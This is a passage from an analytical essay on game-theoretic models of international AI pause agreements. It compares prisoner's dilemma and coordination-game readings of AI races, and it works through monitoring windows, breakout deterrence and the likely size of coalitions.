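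With linear benefits, two identical states always form a stable pair if they can gain anything by cooperating, whatever their cost function. If either leaves, no agreement remains to free-ride on. The small-coalition paradox therefore can't arise between two states. They can still fail to cooperate, but only because one might cheat, and the participation game excludes cheating by assumption.

*The Closing Window* warns that coordination will become harder if AI development spreads to more countries. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find a similar problem among companies racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most human cognitive work. Above a critical number of companies, all of them race even though each expects reaching AGI to leave it worse off.

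### A full pause

For a complete pause with linear benefits, the stable coalition is the smallest group that is better off pausing, as in Barrett's on/off model. The share of gains it secures equals the share of states that join, so four out of five states secure 80 per cent.

This result can change depending on how dangerous AI is. Suppose that each of five states hosts one developer, the developers' risks are independent, and pausing is as bad for a state as a seven-percentage-point increase in catastrophe risk.

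If each of five states has one developer that poses a 2 per cent risk, three states pausing together would cut the total risk by 5.6 percentage points, which isn't enough for them to pause. Four would cut it by 7.6 points, so they pause. The fifth stays out because its own pause would remove only the last two points.

If each developer poses a 50 per cent risk, two states pausing together cut the total risk by 9.4 percentage points, which is enough for a pair to start. A third state then removes another 12.5 points by pausing, a fourth 25 and a fifth 50, so each gains by joining and all five pause. But a state that paused alone would remove only three points, so nobody pausing is also an equilibrium. At this level of risk, the obstacle to a pause is no longer free riding but coordination.

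### A red line

A known threshold has the same effect. In the earlier threshold example, all five countries joined when the threshold was known, but only two joined when it was very uncertain. Nobody has located a comparable threshold for AI, so the result under uncertainty is the better guide for now.

Uncertainty about what it would take to build superintelligence has the opposite effect. Roussel and colleagues find that pausing is rational in more cases when states are less sure of this, because neither side can count on winning. Governments face both kinds of uncertainty, so better science could encourage restraint by making the danger clearer, but it could also encourage racing by making the route to superintelligence clearer.

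### When one state's pause changes another's costs

The standard model leaves out the possibility that a state loses less by pausing when its rivals pause too. Suppose a state that pauses loses 5 − 1.2m when m others pause, and every state gains 1 from each pause, including its own.

| Others pausing | Cost of pausing | Net gain from pausing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | −4.0 |
| 1 | 3.8 | −2.8 |
| 2 | 2.6 | −1.6 |
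| 3 | 1.4 | −0.4 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

All five states pausing is an equilibrium, and so is none of them pausing. A treaty can move the states from the second to the first. Three members gain 0.4 each by pausing together. A fourth would lose by pausing if the fifth kept racing, but the fifth would then want to pause too, so joining raises the fourth's payoff from 3 to 4.8. All five pause, for a total gain of 24. If the cost of pausing had stayed at 5, a pause by all five would have gained them nothing.

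The cost has to fall far enough. If it were 5 − 0.9m, the fifth state would still lose 0.4 by pausing after the other four, so the stable coalition would have four members and secure 60 per cent of the possible gains.

The cost of stopping can also rise as more states stop, because racing becomes more attractive to the rest if the last state still racing is likely to win a decisive advantage. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) gives an example in which strategic control is worth 4 to whoever wins it. If two equal rivals both race, each can expect 2, while a state racing alone gets all 4.

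### Prisoner's dilemma or coordination problem

Much of the debate about AI races concerns which of these effects is stronger. Some authors see a prisoner's dilemma, and others see a coordination problem, also called a trust dilemma or stag hunt.

In both games, states prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race, so public support for a joint slowdown can't show which game they are in. More than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement in favour of pacing, but people in a prisoner's dilemma would sign it too. To distinguish the games, we need to know whether a state would still race if it knew that its rival had stopped, as it would in a prisoner's dilemma.

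Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, starts from a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Cooperation would bring the most growth, but the dominant outcome is mutual sabotage. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) derives the dilemma from a concern with relative power. In its model, a state's security equals its own capability minus ψ times its rival's, where ψ measures the intensity of the rivalry, so a state that pauses alone always loses security. But on that formula alone, two equal states that advance together both become more secure if ψ is below 1, so they would have no reason to want a mutual pause. The dilemma arises only if ψ is above 1, or if the states also count the danger of AI itself.

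Those who see a coordination problem do count it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) gives each state 5 if neither races and 3 if it races alone, on the grounds that racing is dangerous even for the winner. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that any technology powerful enough to justify a race would also be dangerous enough to make racing self-defeating. It would provoke rivals to attack and would be hard to control. Its payoffs are 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for a mutual race and 0 for holding back while the other races. (The printed table gives these payoffs only if the column player's number comes first.)

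With those numbers, a state should hold back if it is at least 11 per cent sure that its rival will. But *The Manhattan Trap* gives another example, in which the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if the United States doesn't. The United States regards a Chinese superintelligence as just as disastrous as losing control of its own, so it races. It would hold back only if it were more than 90 per cent sure that China wouldn't build one. The optimistic conclusion that verification could be "far from perfect" therefore depends on the payoffs in the table, for which there is no direct evidence.

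#### What would settle it

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, give the clearest test. Despite the title, their model allows either game. Two countries each choose between careful and accelerated development. The first to reach AGI gets A and the other gets B. A careful country has a probability x of beating an accelerating one, and both suffer a cost c if either accelerates. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if

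(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

and a coordination game if the inequality is reversed. The left side is what a country gains by accelerating while its rival is careful. If A is 100, B is 40 and x is 0.2, it equals 18. An extra 15 per cent chance of catastrophe would outweigh that if the catastrophe were worse than a loss of 120.

The test becomes harder to pass with more states. If an accelerating state were sure to beat careful rivals, accelerating would raise its chance of being first from 50 to 100 per cent against one rival, and from 20 to 100 per cent against four. The danger would therefore have to be 60 per cent greater with five states than with two to remove the temptation to accelerate.

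*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) objects that a shared catastrophe cancels out of each side's choice because everyone suffers it, so the choice depends on the fear of coming second. In the model of Abraham and colleagues, that is true when the rival is already accelerating, because both countries then bear c whatever the rival's opponent does, but when the rival is being careful, a country can avoid c by being careful too.

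Pausing may reduce the risk of catastrophe even when the rival races. Suppose that two equal states value victory at 1 and defeat at 0, and that a racing state beats a pausing one 80 per cent of the time. Suppose also that a winner that raced has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the figure Roussel and colleagues use, and that a winner that paused has no chance of causing one. Let C be the loss from a catastrophe.

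- If C is below 1.5, each state races whatever the other does.
- Between 1.5 and 7.5, each does what it expects the other to do.
- Above 7.5, each pauses even if the other races.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds the same sequence in a quite different model. Two firms choose how fast to develop while a known safety threshold rises at speed g, below their top speed of 1. A firm's own progress raises its profit at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers it at rate β. Whenever the leading firm is above the threshold, both firms face a constant risk λ per unit of time of a disaster that ends their profits. Joint pacing at the threshold can't last when λ is below (1 − g)(α − β). Pacing and racing are both equilibria when λ is between that limit and (1 − g)α. Above the upper limit, the paper's racing strategy is no longer an equilibrium. The middle range has width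 (1 − g)β, so it exists only because each firm's progress hurts the other.

The two readings therefore describe different levels of danger in much the same game. The relevant level is the one governments believe in, and governments are harder to survey than researchers. Roussel and colleagues cite a survey of more than 2,700 researchers in which between 38 and 51 per cent gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10 per cent chance. They also think the conditions under which a moratorium would be in states' interests are limited for now. On that evidence, a prisoner's dilemma is the safer assumption about governments today, though that could change quickly if governments became more worried.

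### Responding before a lead is decisive

Even in a prisoner's dilemma, a pause can hold if a state that breaks it gains little before the others respond. The usual argument for this relies on future punishment. *Why I Think Pause Is Impossible*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that whoever reaches superintelligence first ends the game, so there may be no later chance to punish anyone. This objection is serious if states discover a violation too late, but weaker if they can respond before anyone reaches superintelligence.

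Fudenberg and Koh calculate how long a rival's progress can stay hidden before pacing can no longer be sustained. With α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5 and a discount rate of 3, pacing and racing are both equilibria for λ between 0.5 and 1. Their formula gives a longest tolerable delay of 0.09 units of time when λ is 0.6, 0.27 when it is 0.75 and 0.61 when it is 0.9. One unit is the time a firm at full speed takes to multiply its profit by about seven if its rival stands still. When λ is barely above 0.5, the danger is only just great enough to make pacing worthwhile, and even a very short delay rules it out.

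Gan applies the same idea to a pause between two countries and adds the cost of monitoring. In the main example, each country gets 2.5 if both pause, 3.2 if it breaks out and the other doesn't respond, 1.0 in a contested race and 0.6 if it waits while the other advances. Because 1.0 is better than 0.6, a country that discovers a breakout will start racing again. A 32 per cent chance of catching a breakout in time is therefore enough to deter cheating, although a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68 per cent of the time.

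The countries will pay for that monitoring only if they have at least 6.9 months to respond to a breakout. This window shrinks during a pause because compute keeps growing, so a secret programme could catch up faster. Gan assumes compute doubles every six months.

| The two countries | Time to respond at the start | How long a pause can last |
|---|---|---|
| One is six months behind, with less compute | 12 months | 18.9 months |
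| One is six months behind, with equal compute | 4.4 months | It can't start |
| Equal; a 6-month lead is decisive | 6 months | It can't start |
| Equal; a 12-month lead is decisive | 12 months | 12.4 months |
| Equal; an 18-month lead is decisive | 18 months | 22.8 months |

Halving the cost of monitoring extends the first pause to 31.8 months, and doubling that cost prevents the pause from starting. If both countries commit to doing the same amount of safety research, the first pause extends to 25.5 months, because cooperation becomes more valuable.

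Gan chose the payoffs for illustration, so these dates aren't forecasts. Gan also assumes that overtaking a paused leader is decisive. In Gan's simulation, though, a follower that overtakes the leader during a 36-month pause still loses the race, because it can no longer learn from the leader. If only the final result matters, the follower gains much less from a breakout than Gan assumes.

Extreme danger makes states less willing to start a race, but it can also make them less willing to punish a rival that does. When Gan uses the simulation's own figures, a race started at the beginning of the pause carries an 80 per cent risk of catastrophe, so a country that discovered a breakout would rather keep waiting than join in. Its threat to respond becomes believable only after about six months of safety research, and the pause can be sustained only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

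### Which larger coalitions are plausible

An agreement between the United States and China has the best support. It doesn't depend on an unusual cost function, and it is also the full coalition if no other state can build frontier AI. Whether the agreement lasts depends on monitoring. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes judging agreements by how much the first state to defect would improve its chance of winning, which matters most in the models above. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* describes proposals in which members hold keys to one another's AI infrastructure and can shut it down by withholding them. If states accepted this arrangement, they could respond to a defection almost immediately.

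A pause by three to five major powers is also plausible, for a reason absent from the environmental models. In those models, coalitions are small because the remaining members keep up most of their abatement after a country leaves. If a major AI power left a pause, the others would have their own reasons to start racing again, and that prospect would deter it from leaving. This argument assumes only that states fear falling behind, which is much better supported than any particular shape of the cost curve. But it doesn't apply to a state too weak to threaten the others, since they would probably keep their pause if it left.

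By contrast, the models give little reason to expect a broad agreement on gradual compute limits if each state would make some cuts on its own. In that case they predict a coalition of two, and only something outside the models could induce a third state to join. Full participation based on a red line would require governments to agree on where the line is.

Proposals for wider coalitions tend to rely on coercion. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would have members restrict the spread of the technology and use diplomatic pressure and economic sanctions against states that try to build it. Such measures could produce a much larger coalition than any in the first table because they penalize states that stay out, but members would have to be willing to impose them. *The Closing Window* doubts that leaders would commit to the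 most extreme measures, such as military force, but argues that leaders worried enough to restrain their own AI industries would probably also be willing to enforce the rules on others.
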